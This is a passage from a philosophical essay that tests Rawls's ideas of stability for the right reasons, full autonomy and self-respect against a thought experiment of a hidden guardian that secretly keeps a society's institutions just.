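Public justification, the third step, occurs when all reasonable citizens have done this and take into account that the others have too. They consider the fact that the consensus exists rather than the contents of each other's doctrines. In a passage that Besch quotes, Rawls says that those contents have "no normative role in public justification".

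A false belief can enter at the second step. *In Search of a Stable Consensus* (Hédoin, 2023) describes the process in symbols. Let R\* be the limited set of reasons that people may use to choose principles, and P\* the set of liberal conceptions that these reasons support. Real citizens have many other reasons, and R_N is the set of all of them. Full justification requires that R_N also support P\*.

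The belief "we keep this country just by ourselves" does not belong in R\*, but it may well be in R_N. Many citizens will have enough other reasons to continue their support without it. But a man whose church taught him that error has no rights might be loyal to religious freedom only because he is proud to belong to a people that has governed itself justly for a century. Without that pride, his reasons would no longer support P\*.

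At the third step, the steered citizens make a different mistake. They take into account a consensus that is smaller than they think.

The "Reply" also gives three conditions for stability for the right reasons. The most reasonable conception of justice must effectively regulate the basic structure. All the reasonable doctrines in society must endorse that conception, and their adherents must be a lasting majority relative to those who reject it. And citizens must nearly always be able to settle fundamental questions by appealing to political reasons.

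A backstop society can meet all three conditions. The steered society probably fails the second, and it is unclear whether the conception of justice or the guardian regulates its basic structure. The shaped society may well meet all three, which is awkward for anyone who thinks shaping is the worst kind of guidance. None of the conditions concerns how people acquired their doctrines, or whether they know everything that keeps their society just. An argument against the shaped society, or against secrecy as such, must therefore draw on something else, such as Rawls's ideal of autonomy or his demand for informed allegiance.

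### Full autonomy

Rawls distinguishes rational autonomy from full autonomy. The representatives in the original position have rational autonomy because they are free to pursue the interests of the people they represent. Citizens have full autonomy when they act from principles of justice that they know and endorse, and that they would give themselves if they were fairly represented as free and equal persons. Weber connects rational autonomy with people's conceptions of the good and full autonomy with the domain of the political.

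Acting *from* a principle takes more than acting in line with it. An employee whose company deducts her taxes acts in line with the tax law whatever she thinks of it. She also acts from a principle of justice if she pays because she understands the system and thinks it fair.

In the "Reply", Rawls says that citizens have full political autonomy when they understand and endorse their constitution and laws, and revise them as circumstances change, moved by their sense of justice. Citizens under a backstop guardian do all this, though they revise their laboratory laws badly because they don't know about the near misses. The steered citizens understand the text of their constitution but not who holds final authority in their country. They also can't make certain revisions, because the guardian would defeat any party that tried.

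Many good constitutions also forbid some changes. Germany's Basic Law, for example, rules out amendments that would abolish its protection of human dignity. But every German can read that clause, and lawyers argue about what it covers, whereas the steered citizens wrongly think that only their laws and their own decency protect the minority.

Habermas criticized Rawls for leaving citizens too little to do. He argued that the philosopher has already worked out the principles, so citizens who live under a just constitution can't experience its founding again as their own act. Rawls replied that each generation can reexamine the constitution, and that people can be autonomous under just institutions they didn't found. Both views count against the steering guardian, because its citizens lack the full authorship of their political order that Habermas wants for them and are less free to revise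 what they inherited than Rawls supposes.

Some religious people object to the ideal of full autonomy itself. They believe that God, not they themselves, gave the moral laws and that their part is to obey. Rawls answers that full autonomy is only a political ideal. A woman can regard herself as God's servant in every part of her life and still act as one equal citizen among others when she votes.

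Rawls had set a more demanding standard in *A Theory of Justice*. Weithman explains that citizens in the society it describes keep their sense of justice partly because they all want to live autonomously. If citizens of the steered society also act justly partly because they want to govern themselves, they don't fully have the self-government that helps make justice worthwhile to them.

### The argument against the guarded society

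We can now state the argument against the guarded society:

1. A society is stable for the right reasons only if its citizens' moral support for its institutions is informed.
2. In the guarded society, citizens are wrong about who keeps their institutions just.
3. Their support depends on what they believe about this.
4. Support that depends on such a mistake is not informed.
5. So the guarded society is not stable for the right reasons.

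The second premise fits only the steering guardian well. Under a backstop guardian, citizens really do keep their institutions just, but they are wrong about what keeps them alive. Under a shaping guardian, citizens also uphold their institutions through their own conduct, but they are wrong about why they want to.

The first premise depends on what "informed" means. Nobody can know everything about her society, so Rawls can't require that. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) says that public justification appeals to "ascertainable evidence and facts open to public view". In Hédoin's account, citizens need to *justifiably believe* that everyone has sufficient shared reasons to act rightly, and a justified belief can be false. If informed support only has to follow the available evidence, the steered citizens' support counts as informed.

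Reasoning well from whatever evidence one has seems too low a standard for informed support. Suppose a jury reasons flawlessly from genuine documents, but someone has secretly removed every document that supported the opposite verdict. The jurors have done nothing wrong, and their verdict may even be correct, but we wouldn't call them well informed. By that standard, sufficiently skillful propaganda could produce informed support.

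Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. A defender of the guardian can deny it because the citizens endorse the two principles, which are exactly as good as the citizens think. A reader who loves a novel and later learns that a ghostwriter wrote half of it has reason to think less of the supposed author, but not of the book. If she had voted for it as best novel, her vote would still make sense, but a vote for the supposed author as best novelist would not.

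Citizens' support for their institutions similarly has several parts. A citizen may support the constitution because it treats people as free and equal, which is like admiring the book. She may also do her share because she trusts other citizens to do theirs, or feel loyal to her country because she believes it has always corrected its own mistakes. These attitudes are more like admiring the author. The third premise is false of the first part and true of the others, at least under the steering guardian. How much a person's support depends on the false belief varies, from heavily for a man who is loyal only out of national pride to hardly at all for a citizen who would defend religious freedom even among people she couldn't trust.

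### How this mistake differs from ordinary ones

People in every real democracy believe false things about their institutions. They credit a famous speech for a law that owed more to a deal over a railway line, or think that the central bank keeps their savings in a vault. If such errors disqualified their support, no society could be stable for the right reasons. So a critic of the guarded society has to explain why its citizens' mistake is different.

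Citizens' support for their institutions isn't made worse merely because there is a fact they will never discover. Suppose a country's founders settled a tied vote on the constitution by tossing a coin, and a fire destroyed the only record. Nobody will ever learn about the coin, but people who support the constitution today because it is fair are not worse supporters for that. Deliberately keeping citizens in the dark doesn't by itself make their support worse either. If a ministry hides the fact that the composer of the national anthem stole the tune, it behaves badly, but the citizens' support for their courts is as informed as before.

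What the citizens are mistaken about matters more. They need to know who exercises political power over them now, even if they don't need to know who tossed a coin two centuries ago. For Rawls, democratic citizens "exercise ultimate political power as a collective body" and must give one another reasons for how they use it. The steered citizens think they are in this relationship, but on the gravest questions they are subject to an agent that gives them no reasons and needs none from them. Their ignorance protects it from challenge.

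Under the backstop guardian, the citizens' mistake is less serious by this standard. The guardian uses power when it spoils the samples, and the laboratory's owners might reasonably want an explanation, but it doesn't make the laws or choose who does. So the citizens still know who governs them, even though they are wrong about who protects them. This mistake can still damage their support if, for example, they back their government mainly because they think it has kept them so safe.

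### Would they endorse it if they knew?

A defender can also accept that the citizens' support is uninformed but argue that this is harmless, because the citizens would still support the order if they learned the truth.

Rawls himself sometimes relies on what people would have thought or chosen. He doesn't know whether the American Abolitionists and Martin Luther King saw themselves as meeting his requirement to back religious arguments with political reasons. But he says they could have, and would have if they had known and accepted the idea of public reason. He also asks what representatives would choose in the original position, which is hypothetical.

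Besch argues, however, that Rawls offers the original position as a tool to help actual reasonable citizens clarify their own judgments, and that they may reject its results if they can't accept them on reflection. On this reading, a conception of justice is reasonable only if actual reasonable citizens can coherently accept it, so a defender can't simply replace them with imaginary people who know more.

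Yalcin (2015) argues in *A defence of public reason* that the idea of an overlapping consensus shows only that each citizen *could* accept the priority of justice in accordance with her own doctrine. If possible acceptance is enough, it may not matter that the guarded citizens haven't had the chance to consider the guardian.

But even if possible acceptance can help to justify principles, it can't stabilize a society. Stability for the right reasons depends on what actually keeps institutions just, and support that people would give in other circumstances doesn't do that. The King example doesn't show otherwise, since he publicly gave the political arguments that Rawls wanted. The only hypothetical part is what he would have thought of Rawls's description of them.

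Many citizens who would welcome the guardian's help might also not endorse its secrecy. They might be glad that it saved them and want it to continue openly, but still object that it never told them. A patient can be grateful for an operation that saved her life and furious that the surgeon performed it without asking her. Since the dispute is about secrecy, a defender needs the citizens to endorse the secrecy as well as the help.

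Even if citizens approved of the guardian, they could do so from the wrong motive. Rawls asks whether people who grow up under just institutions would be free of certain destructive attitudes, including a will to dominate others and a tendency to submit to them. If citizens approved because they had become used to obeying something stronger than themselves, that would be a bad sign. The guardian's strength also makes approval easier to get. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant thought a ruler with irresistible power could announce that he would punish rebellion with death, because the announcement wouldn't defeat his purpose. This implies that the stronger a despot is, the more of his policies pass Kant's publicity test.

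Suppose the citizens would not endorse the arrangement. If they would also withdraw their support from the institutions, the third premise is true of them and the argument succeeds. But they might reject the guardian and keep the constitution, because they still think the two principles are right and would rather accept the risks of living without a guardian. The guardian would then have no claim to their consent, but their support for their institutions would be sounder than the argument implies. This response is more likely under a backstop guardian than under a steering guardian.

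### A believer in providence

Esther, a schoolteacher in the steered society, believes that God secretly guides history. When the party that wanted to disenfranchise the minority lost, she thanked God for softening people's hearts. She votes in every election, defends religious freedom for people she thinks are mistaken, and supports the constitution because she believes that God made all people equal.

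Rawls can count Esther as a reasonable citizen. In a July 1998 letter to his editor, printed in *Political Liberalism*, he wrote that the major religions, "except for fundamentalism", can support constitutional democracy even though they rest on the authority of a church or a sacred text. He also imagined believers accepting constitutional limits as the limits God sets to human liberty. In his second inaugural address, Abraham Lincoln suggested that God had willed the American Civil War as a punishment for slavery, and Rawls was inclined to think the address compatible with public reason.

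So someone can think that a hidden power directs her country and still support its institutions for the right reasons. This is already a problem for the third premise. Esther doesn't believe that citizens alone maintain their institutions, so her support can't depend on that belief.

The problem is harder if Esther is right about God, because then every secular citizen of every real democracy is, much like the guarded citizens, unaware of a hidden guide. If that ignorance were enough to spoil support, nobody could say whether any democracy was stable for the right reasons without first settling whether God intervenes in history. Rawls can't accept this, because he wants a conception of justice that, as Forst explains in *Political Liberalism*, an essay on Rawls's book, "does not depend on any comprehensive doctrine for its validity". A Rawlsian therefore has to concede that ignorance of a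 hidden guide doesn't spoil support by itself.

Another difference from the guardian's case is that Esther's faith already included a guiding God when she fitted the constitution into it. If someone proved to her that God exists and intervenes, she would have no reason to support the constitution any less. The guarded citizens have never reconciled their constitution with the existence of the guardian, and only some of them could. So a true belief in a hidden guide need not weaken people's support, but ignorance of one might, because their support may depend on a belief they would give up if they learned the truth.

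The two cases also involve different kinds of fact. Reasonable people will continue to disagree about providence, so Rawls asks them not to rest their public arguments on it. By contrast, an engineer with access to the right records could find out who moved the memo to the top of the news feeds. Citizens would normally be entitled to use such an ordinary fact about an election in public argument, but the guardian has hidden it from them.

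If the guardian never leaves records, this difference gets smaller. A citizen who believed in such a guardian would have no more public evidence than Esther has for God, and the citizen's neighbors would probably treat the belief as a sort of religion. Still, the guardian concealed something that people could otherwise have found out, whereas, as far as a political theory can assume, no one is hiding records that would settle whether providence exists.

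A third possible difference is that many believers think God works through people's free choices and doesn't compete with them. Esther can then say that both God and the voters protected the minority. This helps the critic less than it seems, because a shaping guardian could also claim to work through people's choices, since the employers freely hire migrants once their distrust is gone. Weithman notes that Kant may have thought people need divine aid to keep a good will. Rawls wanted a natural explanation, and relied on the human tendency to return good for good. Like a theologian who believes in grace, a defender of the shaping guardian can say that people act justly of their own will, even though they needed help to have that will.

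### Acceptance that power has produced

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought political theory should begin with power and the problem of order, not with morality. His critical theory principle, which he states in an essay collected in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), says that if people accept a justification of someone's power only because that same power made them accept it, their acceptance doesn't count in favor of the justification. For example, if landowners run the village school and teach the tenants' children that God wants them to be tenants, the landowners can't later defend their position by pointing out that the tenants are content.

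Williams's principle doesn't quite fit the shaping guardian. The employers have come to accept fair hiring laws, but the guardian produced that acceptance, not the state that enforces the laws. And the employers can't have accepted a justification of the guardian's power, because they have never heard of the guardian. The principle would apply directly if the guardian also made people comfortable with hidden guidance and then cited their comfort to justify its power. It also applies, though less directly, if we treat the guardian and the state as a single system of power, which is reasonable if the state's laws last only because the guardian prepares people to accept them.

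The employers also differ from the tenants because they were the stronger party. The guardian removed an attitude that helped the employers exclude migrants, and nobody taught the migrants to accept exclusion. The usual worry about manufactured acceptance, that it serves the powerful at the expense of the weak, therefore mostly does not apply here. A weaker worry remains because the guardian is by far the most powerful party and has made people easier for it to manage.

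Williams's principle, if read too broadly, also rules out ordinary moral education. Parents and schools have power over children and teach them to accept it. A four-year-old learns to share her toys because her father praises her for it, long before she can follow an argument about fairness. Rawls expects just institutions to give people the sense of justice that supports those institutions. Williams recognized that it is hard to say when power has produced acceptance in the sense that matters.

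In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls suggests a way to separate education from manipulation. Moral teaching should give children as much explanation as they can understand at each age and prepare them to see later why the standards they learned are justified. He denies that a sense of justice acquired this way is a device that people in authority have planted in us to make us obey. The little girl's father can explain himself when she is ten, and at fifteen she can tell him he was wrong, but the employers never get an explanation.

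Rawls also sets conditions on how adults may try to change each other's minds. They may argue from religious premises they don't share, to show a believer that her own faith supports a democratic conception of justice. He calls this conjecture, and requires it to be "sincere and not manipulative", with speakers openly explaining what they are doing. Someone could have reminded the employers of the commandment in their own scriptures to welcome strangers. The employers might not have listened, and the guardian stepped in only after arguments had failed, but if this argument had changed their minds, they would have known why.

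In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams offers an easier test to use. We ask whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Most people who learn that their parents taught them to share by praising them still think sharing is good. The tenants might well stop believing that God wants them to be tenants if they learned who paid the teacher.

The employers' answer probably depends on when we ask. On the first morning, an employer might find no reason for his new attitude except that something happened in the night. Five years later, he has worked with dozens of migrants, promoted several, and seen that his old fears were groundless. If he then learned about the guardian, he could be angry about what it did and still keep his opinion of his staff, because he has evidence for it.

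The original cause of a person's support can therefore differ from what sustains it now, and Rawls's demand for reasoned allegiance is mainly about what sustains it. On that reading, a shaped society could become stable for the right reasons over time, provided the guardian stops and people's experience confirms their new attitudes. The guardian would still have wronged the employers by changing their minds without permission. But if it has to renew the change every night, nothing the employers have seen or thought is sustaining their new attitudes, and the society does not become more stable for the right reasons however much time passes.

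### Is the requirement worth keeping?

Some philosophers think Rawls is wrong to require stability for the right reasons. If they are correct, a guarded society might fail his requirement without being any worse.

Young argues that moral support can't provide the stability Rawls promises. If support for the political conception is never to weaken, citizens must care about it at least as much as they care about the most precious parts of their own doctrines. Otherwise, a change in circumstances could lead a devout citizen to think it right to impose her religion on everyone. Rawls admits that people may withdraw their support, and Young infers that Rawls has no solution to the problem of stability. But Young is asking for something close to a guarantee, and Rawls can say that an overlapping consensus is more likely to last than a truce, even if some citizens may leave it.

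*Stability, Political and Conception*, a response to Weithman, is skeptical for a different reason. It expects most readers to find Rawls's position on stability "extreme and improbable", and doubts that Weithman can rely so heavily on the distinction between inherent and imposed stability. The guarded society somewhat supports this doubt. In the shaped society, people uphold justice by their own conduct, but a hidden agent gave them their motives, so it is hard to say whether the stability is inherent or imposed.

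Other critics want to replace shared reasons with convergence, in which each citizen supports the same rules for her own reasons, even if others don't share them. According to Hédoin, these critics mainly argue that public reason can't assure people in a very diverse society that others will do their part. But convergence would make false beliefs more important, because the political order would depend on citizens' private reasons, including the false ones. When citizens support the constitution for shared political reasons, that support doesn't depend on a citizen's mistaken pride in her country's independence.

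In a qualified defense of Rawls, Hédoin suggests that members of a well-ordered society can solve the assurance problem by "community-based reasoning", in which they use their shared membership in a community to form expectations about one another. He concedes that this solution is fragile if some members are unreasonable. Such reasoning would mislead a decent citizen of a steered society. If she expects other members of her community to think as she does, she will overestimate how many of them would protect the minority, and the election results will seem to confirm her estimate.

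The debate continues. *Rawls, overlapping consensus, and stability for the right reasons* (2026), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook on the Philosophy of John Rawls*, examines whether the requirement deserves the "crucial importance" Rawls gives it.

The answer depends partly on why citizens should be required to support their institutions for the right reasons. If the only purpose is to make the institutions last longer, Young's objection is serious, and a guarded society doesn't need the requirement, because the guardian will make its institutions last whatever the citizens' reasons are. But Rawls also has a moral purpose. He thinks that people who share political power should be able to justify its use to one another, and a guarantee that the institutions will last doesn't enable them to do this.

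Suppose the founders of a republic can choose between two futures. In one, citizens govern themselves, and their institutions have a 95 percent chance of staying just for a century. In the other, a guardian steers the citizens and guarantees that their institutions stay just for that century, and nobody will remember the choice. If the founders cared only about how long justice lasted, they would choose the guardian without hesitation. Many people would hesitate, which suggests that they want something from self-government besides good results.

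But the members of a vulnerable minority might not hesitate for long. They would bear most of the 5 percent risk, and they could fairly ask why they should risk losing the vote so that everyone else can be the ones who really protect them. Rawls's requirement is easier to defend as one important value among others than as something worth that risk. The requirement also gives them much less reason to refuse a backstop guardian, which would leave citizens' relations with one another almost unchanged.

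## Self-respect and its social bases

The minority may care more about keeping the vote than about who protects it. But the vote is also a public sign that others regard them as equals, and Rawls thought people normally need such signs to respect themselves.

### Worth and confidence

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls divides self-respect into a person's "secure conviction" that her plan of life is worth carrying out and her confidence that she can carry it out, so far as that is up to her. Marta, for example, spends her weekends mapping where birds nest in her county. If she came to think the map was silly, she would lose some of her sense of worth. If she still thought it worth making but believed she would never learn to tell a marsh warbler from a reed warbler, she would lose some of her confidence. Either way, she would probably stop working on the map.

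Rawls calls self-respect "perhaps the most important primary good" because people who lack it may have money, free time and every legal liberty, and still find nothing worth doing with them. He says the parties in the original position would want to avoid the social conditions that undermine it "at almost any cost". Penny (2015), in *Self-Respect in the Just Society*, calls this remark uncharacteristically strident and complains that Rawls explains it only in fragments.

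In Rawls's account, people's sense of worth has two main supports. The first is having plans that use their abilities in interesting ways, because people usually enjoy an activity more when it draws on skills they have developed. The second is having people they esteem appreciate what they do. Those people needn't be distinguished, and it is normally enough for each person to belong to one group whose members value her efforts, however her work compares with a professional's. Marta's birdwatching club is such a group. None of the three guardians has any reason to interfere with it, so much of what people rely on for their sense of worth survives in every version of the guarded society.

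In his later work, Rawls says that the primary good is the social bases of self-respect, not the attitude itself. In *Completing Rawls's Arguments for Equal Political Liberty and its Fair Value*, Meena Krishnamurthy finds two reasons for this in his writings. First, a state can't distribute an attitude, and trying to do so would interfere too much in private life. Second, people have to learn to see themselves as free and equal citizens, and they learn this from the public culture that their institutions help to create.

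A shaping guardian, however, could give people the attitude of self-respect directly. Suppose it visits a country where only landowners may vote, and makes every farmhand certain that his plans are worthwhile and that he can carry them out. The country would still be unjust, because the first principle requires that everyone have the vote. It would also be strange to say that the farmhands at least had the social bases of self-respect, since the landowners would think as little of them as before. So the social bases must matter for more than the attitude they produce.

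### Servility and self-esteem

Rawls uses "self-respect" and "self-esteem" interchangeably, but many philosophers don't. In *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977), Stephen Darwall distinguished recognition respect from appraisal respect. We show people recognition respect when we give proper weight to what they are, such as persons with rights. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone's character or conduct, which they have to earn. We can have a very low opinion of a dishonest accountant and still owe him the recognition respect of a fair trial.

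People can have both kinds of respect for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) distinguishes both from self-esteem, which is a good opinion of oneself that can rest on anything one values. A man can have high self-esteem because he tells good jokes, or because his friends admire his success at robbing people.

Thomas Hill's best-known example is a wife who defers to her husband about everything. She lives where he wants, sees the friends he likes, and is proud of being a good wife. In *Servility and self-respect*, first published in 1973, Hill (2012) asks why this should be a moral defect if she sacrifices only her own interests. His answer, summarized in *Self-respect reconsidered* (Hill, 2012), is that she fails to appreciate her equal basic rights, either because she doesn't know that she is an equal or because she cares too little about being one. According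 to *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself* (Stark, 1997), Hill thinks that she violates a duty to herself. So she lacks recognition self-respect, although she feels good about herself.

The guarded citizens are not servile. They know their rights, value them, and would be furious if someone openly tried to rig an election. Unlike the wife, they know how much their own claims should count. But they are wrong about who makes some of the decisions, whereas she knows that her husband decides.

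### How public respect supports self-respect

Section 29 of *A Theory of Justice* argues that publicly following the two principles supports self-respect. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People need self-respect to pursue their plans with satisfaction.
2. A person's self-respect normally depends on the respect of others.
3. Citizens can publicly express respect for one another through the institutions they share.
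4. They do so when they publicly follow the two principles.
5. So public recognition of the two principles supports everyone's self-respect.

This gives the parties in the original position a reason to choose these principles. Rawls adds that the effect reinforces itself, because people who respect themselves are more likely to respect others.

Comparing the two principles with the principle of average utility, under which a society should make people's average well-being as high as possible, shows why the two express respect. Suppose we can measure well-being, and that ten people in a hundred are at 20 while the other ninety are at 50, for an average of 47. A society that follows the principle of average utility would adopt a reform that lowered the ten to 15 and raised the ninety to 60, because the average would rise to 55.5.

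The reform asks the ten people to accept worse prospects for their whole lives so that people who already have more can have more still. Rawls thinks the ten would naturally find it harder to believe in their own worth, even if nobody thinks their aims are trivial. In a society that follows his principles, the better-off turn down gains of this kind, and everyone knows it.

A utilitarian can reply that average utility already includes the harm of losing self-respect. If people are happier when they believe in Rawls's two principles, the utilitarian will encourage that belief. Rawls answers that the dispute is about which principle should be a society's public charter. Anyone who proposes the principle of utility for this role has to accept the effects of everyone knowing that it is the charter, and can't also claim the self-respect that people would get from following different principles.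 If publicly following the two principles produces the highest average utility, then even parties who cared only about average utility would choose them, and Rawls thinks it would be a mistake to call the principles utilitarian.

Unlike this utilitarian, the guardian wants people to follow the principles they believe in. But a defender of steering who counts the minority's self-respect among its benefits argues similarly. Members of the minority feel sure of their worth partly because they think their fellow citizens chose to protect them. They would feel less sure if everyone knew what happened in the last week of the campaign. Rawls's reply suggests that a benefit that depends on concealment in this way shouldn't count in favor of the arrangement.

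For the minority, the public culture of the steered society is like a retirement card with forty signatures, fifteen of which the organizer forged because those colleagues refused to sign. The other twenty-five do appreciate the retiree, and she is right to be touched by what they wrote, but she overestimates how many colleagues feel that way. Under a backstop guardian, all the signatures would be genuine. Under a shaping guardian, all forty colleagues would sign and mean it, but fifteen would do so only because someone had changed their feelings overnight.

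Rawls also says the parties would accept a duty of mutual respect. It requires people to treat one another civilly and to be willing to explain their actions, "especially when the claims of others are overruled". The steering guardian overrules the supporters of the party it defeats and gives them no explanation. Many of them wanted something unjust, but Rawls doesn't say that we owe no explanation to people who are wrong.

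### Equal citizenship as a source of status

Most people care how they rank among others. If rank depended on income, one person could rise only by passing someone else, and people could never work together to improve everyone's self-respect. Rawls therefore wants citizens to get their status from equal citizenship, which everyone can have in full. Two neighbors with very different salaries, for example, have the same right to vote. Those with less money also have no reason to think themselves inferior, because in a well-ordered society nobody thinks the rich morally deserve their larger share.

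Accepting less than equal political liberty would therefore weaken people's political position and publicly mark them as inferior. Krishnamurthy gives the example of a country that denies the vote to racial minorities. The exclusion implies that their judgment about justice is worth less than other people's. It also makes it likely that the law will neglect their interests, which implies that their plans matter less. Unequal influence can lead to neglect even when everyone can vote. When the rich pay for political campaigns, the province where most of the poor live may get the garbage dumps and the bad roads.

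A steering guardian prevents this neglect by keeping the laws just for everyone, but it also overrides the voters' judgment about justice when they are about to make a grave mistake. A defender of the guardian can reply that the insult Krishnamurthy describes is comparative, since she grants that if nobody had a vote, nobody would be degraded by ranking below others. The guardian can overrule citizens of any race or class, and nobody knows that it does, so no group is publicly told that its judgment is inferior.

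This seems largely right about how citizens stand toward one another, except that the guardian gives an advantage to those who agree with it. But people also take equal citizenship to mean that together they have the last word, and in the steered society this is false on the gravest questions of justice.

The defender can draw more support from Rawls's discussion of John Stuart Mill. Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes. They would be too few to rule by themselves, but they could often tip the result toward justice when larger groups canceled each other out. This is close to what a guardian does when it moves a memo in a close election. Rawls requires a justification that people with fewer votes could accept, which depends first on whether the scheme makes their other liberties more secure. If it does, he allows that plural voting "may be perfectly just".

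The philosopher Steven Wall asks how Rawls can say this and also hold that self-respect requires political liberties of equal worth. Krishnamurthy answers that Mill's scheme is very unlikely to meet Rawls's condition in practice, because educated people favor their own interests like everyone else and will misjudge what helps the least advantaged. This answer fails for a guardian that is assumed to be impartial.

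But Krishnamurthy also argues that equal political liberty affirms people's capacity to judge questions of justice, whatever results that liberty produces, and this argument does count against the guardian. Mill's scheme would also be a law, so people with one vote would know that others had three, and could read the case for the law and campaign to repeal it. Mill thought that only a fool would be offended by acknowledging that other people's opinions deserve more weight than his own, but the steered citizens have never acknowledged this.

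Rawls considers another way to secure self-respect without equal liberty, a caste society whose members believe that providence assigned them their stations and regards them all as equally noble. He replies that a well-ordered society can't control envy and similar attitudes by spreading "false or unfounded beliefs". Krishnamurthy finds this reply unsatisfying because it relies on calling a religious belief false. In her view, Rawls should say that people who see themselves as free and equal citizens value their own role in political decisions, and that a caste system can't affirm that role for those at the bottom.

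Both replies count against steering, because the citizens wrongly believe they have the last word, and their role in political decisions, which they value, is smaller than they think. The replies are weak objections to a backstop guardian.

### Sharing an achievement

People can also respect themselves for what they do with others. Rawls imagines a group of musicians who could each have learned any instrument in the orchestra equally well. Each perfects only one, and when the others play, she hears abilities she might have developed herself. He calls such an activity a social union. Its participants share a final end, value the activity for its own sake and can publicly recognize what each contributes.

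Wanting the same thing doesn't make people partners. Grant and Lee, the opposing generals in the American Civil War, both wanted to hold the city of Richmond. By contrast, two teams trying to beat each other can share the aim of playing a good game.

Rawls describes a well-ordered society as a social union of social unions, whose members share the aim of making just institutions work. They can enjoy one another's fairness as players enjoy a good move by the other side, and they share ties of civic friendship.

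Now suppose the orchestra has electronic instruments and, instead of a hidden musician who covers mistakes, a secret device that corrects wrong notes before they sound. The oboist plays an F, but everyone, including her, hears the F sharp the composer wrote.

How much of the performance is the players' own depends partly on how many notes the device corrects. If it changes four notes in a symphony, they still performed it, but if it changes a third of them, they can hardly take credit for what the audience heard. It also matters which notes it changes. Four corrections in the solo everyone came to hear could make a large difference, and a steering guardian likewise acts rarely but on the questions that matter most.

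The players' respect for one another can be real even if the device corrects a great deal. The oboist keeps time, listens to the others and plays more quietly so that people can hear the flute, and the flutist is right to be grateful. In the steered society, the citizens who voted to protect the minority acted fairly, and their civic friendship with the minority is real, even though they succeeded partly because of someone else. The minority's friendship with those who voted against protecting it is less secure than it looks.

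A shaping guardian would instead retrain the oboist's fingers while she slept. She would then play the F sharp herself, so the performance would be the players' own in a way that the corrected one is not. But she would be wrong to credit her hours of practice for the note.

Rawls says that members of a social union must agree on how they will work together and be able to recognize what everyone contributes, which rules out a corrector they don't know about. A defender might still count the hidden corrector as another member of the orchestra, because people in a social union rely on others to do what they can't do themselves and take pride in the whole. Rawls also allows that a game may serve social purposes that none of the players knows about. If the players in the orchestra learned about the corrector, they might welcome it as they welcome the piano tuner, and it could then become part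 of their social union.

### What remains under each guardian

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls's social bases of self-respect include basic rights and liberties, the resources people need for their plans, a variety of associations, the norms for how citizens treat one another in public, and the messages institutions convey about people's worth. The table applies these to the three guardians and adds two more, the final say over basic questions of justice and the shared achievement of upholding just institutions.

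Citizens never see a social base disappear, because they don't know about the guardian. In the table, a base "only appears to remain" if citizens wrongly believe they have it, and it "disappears" if they lack it and don't know they are missing anything like it.

| Social base | Backstop guardian | Steering guardian | Shaping guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal legal rights | Remain | Remain | Remain, though the guardian interferes with freedom of thought |
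| Income, wealth and opportunities | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Associations that value people's efforts | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Respect from fellow citizens | Remains | Remains among most, only appears to remain among the minority's opponents | Remains, partly because of the guardian |
| Final say over basic questions of justice | Remains | Only appears to remain | Remains if the guardian leaves political views alone |
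| An explanation from whoever overrules people | Remains in politics, disappears for the laboratory's owners | Disappears for the defeated party | Disappears for the employers |
| Shared achievement of keeping institutions just | Remains | Remains in part, since some of it is the guardian's work | Remains in conduct, though the guardian supplied some of the motives |

The steered citizens keep the social bases of self-respect that are easiest to measure, such as rights and incomes. Penny argues that equal rights support self-respect only in a society with a certain fraternal spirit, which the difference principle and fair equality of opportunity help to create, though Rawls sometimes writes as if equal rights were enough. If Penny is right, the minority's equal rights support its members' self-respect less than they would if voters had protected those rights without being steered. The members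 can't know this, and probably feel as much fraternity as anyone.

### Attitude, warranted attitude or standing

Whether the steered citizens lack self-respect, or only some of its social bases, depends on what self-respect is. Penny reports that critics accuse Rawls of confusing self-respect with other goods or combining several goods under one name. Rawls's texts give some support to three readings of the term.

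On the simplest reading, self-respect is an attitude. Rawls's definition refers to a person's "sense" of her own value, and he explains its importance by describing the apathy and cynicism of people who have lost it. In *Rawlsian Self-Respect* (2012), Cynthia Stark argues that his notion is unambiguous. She thinks he mainly wanted to show that his principles protect the sense of worth of people who end up with less in the market. The guarded society gives poor people this protection, and its citizens have as much of the attitude as Rawls could want. The minority probably has more self-respect than it would have had without the guardian, since losing the vote would have been humiliating.

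Nir Eyal, in *"Perhaps the Most Important Primary Good"* (2005), argues that Rawls confuses self-respect with confidence in one's particular plans and abilities. He also finds in Rawls's work an unstated principle that ranks above the two official ones and requires a society to equalize each social basis of self-respect. The steered society would violate this principle, because most citizens have the sincere respect of nearly everyone they meet, while members of the minority live among many people who would have taken away their vote. But if the guardian stopped steering, these people would think no better of the minority, and the inequality would be much worse.

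On a second reading, the attitude must also be warranted. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes a similar contrast. On a subjective view, people have self-respect as long as they value themselves by their own standards, while on an objective view, some attitudes and actions show self-respect whatever the person's standards are.

Rawls's discussion of happiness supports the second reading. He considers calling a man happy if he wrongly believes that his plan of life is going well and, by luck, never finds out. Such a man lives in a "fool's paradise", and Rawls prefers a definition on which a happy person's confidence rests on "sound beliefs". He admits that his case for this definition isn't strictly an argument, and he is defining happiness, not self-respect. But self-respect also includes confidence in one's plans, and it would be odd if that confidence could rest on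 a delusion when happiness requires sound beliefs.

Gerald Doppelt argues in *The Place of Self-Respect in a Theory of Justice* (2009) that Rawls treats self-respect as an empirical notion, and that a theory of justice needs a normative notion of justified self-respect instead. Krishnamurthy thinks Rawls already has a normative one. On her reading, he claims that people without an equal vote have good reason to feel worse about themselves, not just that they will.

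Much of the steered citizens' self-respect is warranted. Marta is right that her map is worth making and that she can tell the two warblers apart, and neither belief depends on who decides elections. But she may also be proud to belong to a people that protected its minority without help. Her evidence supports that belief, but the belief is false, so her pride is warranted only if good evidence is enough. Rawls's remark about the fool's paradise suggests that he thinks the belief must also be true.

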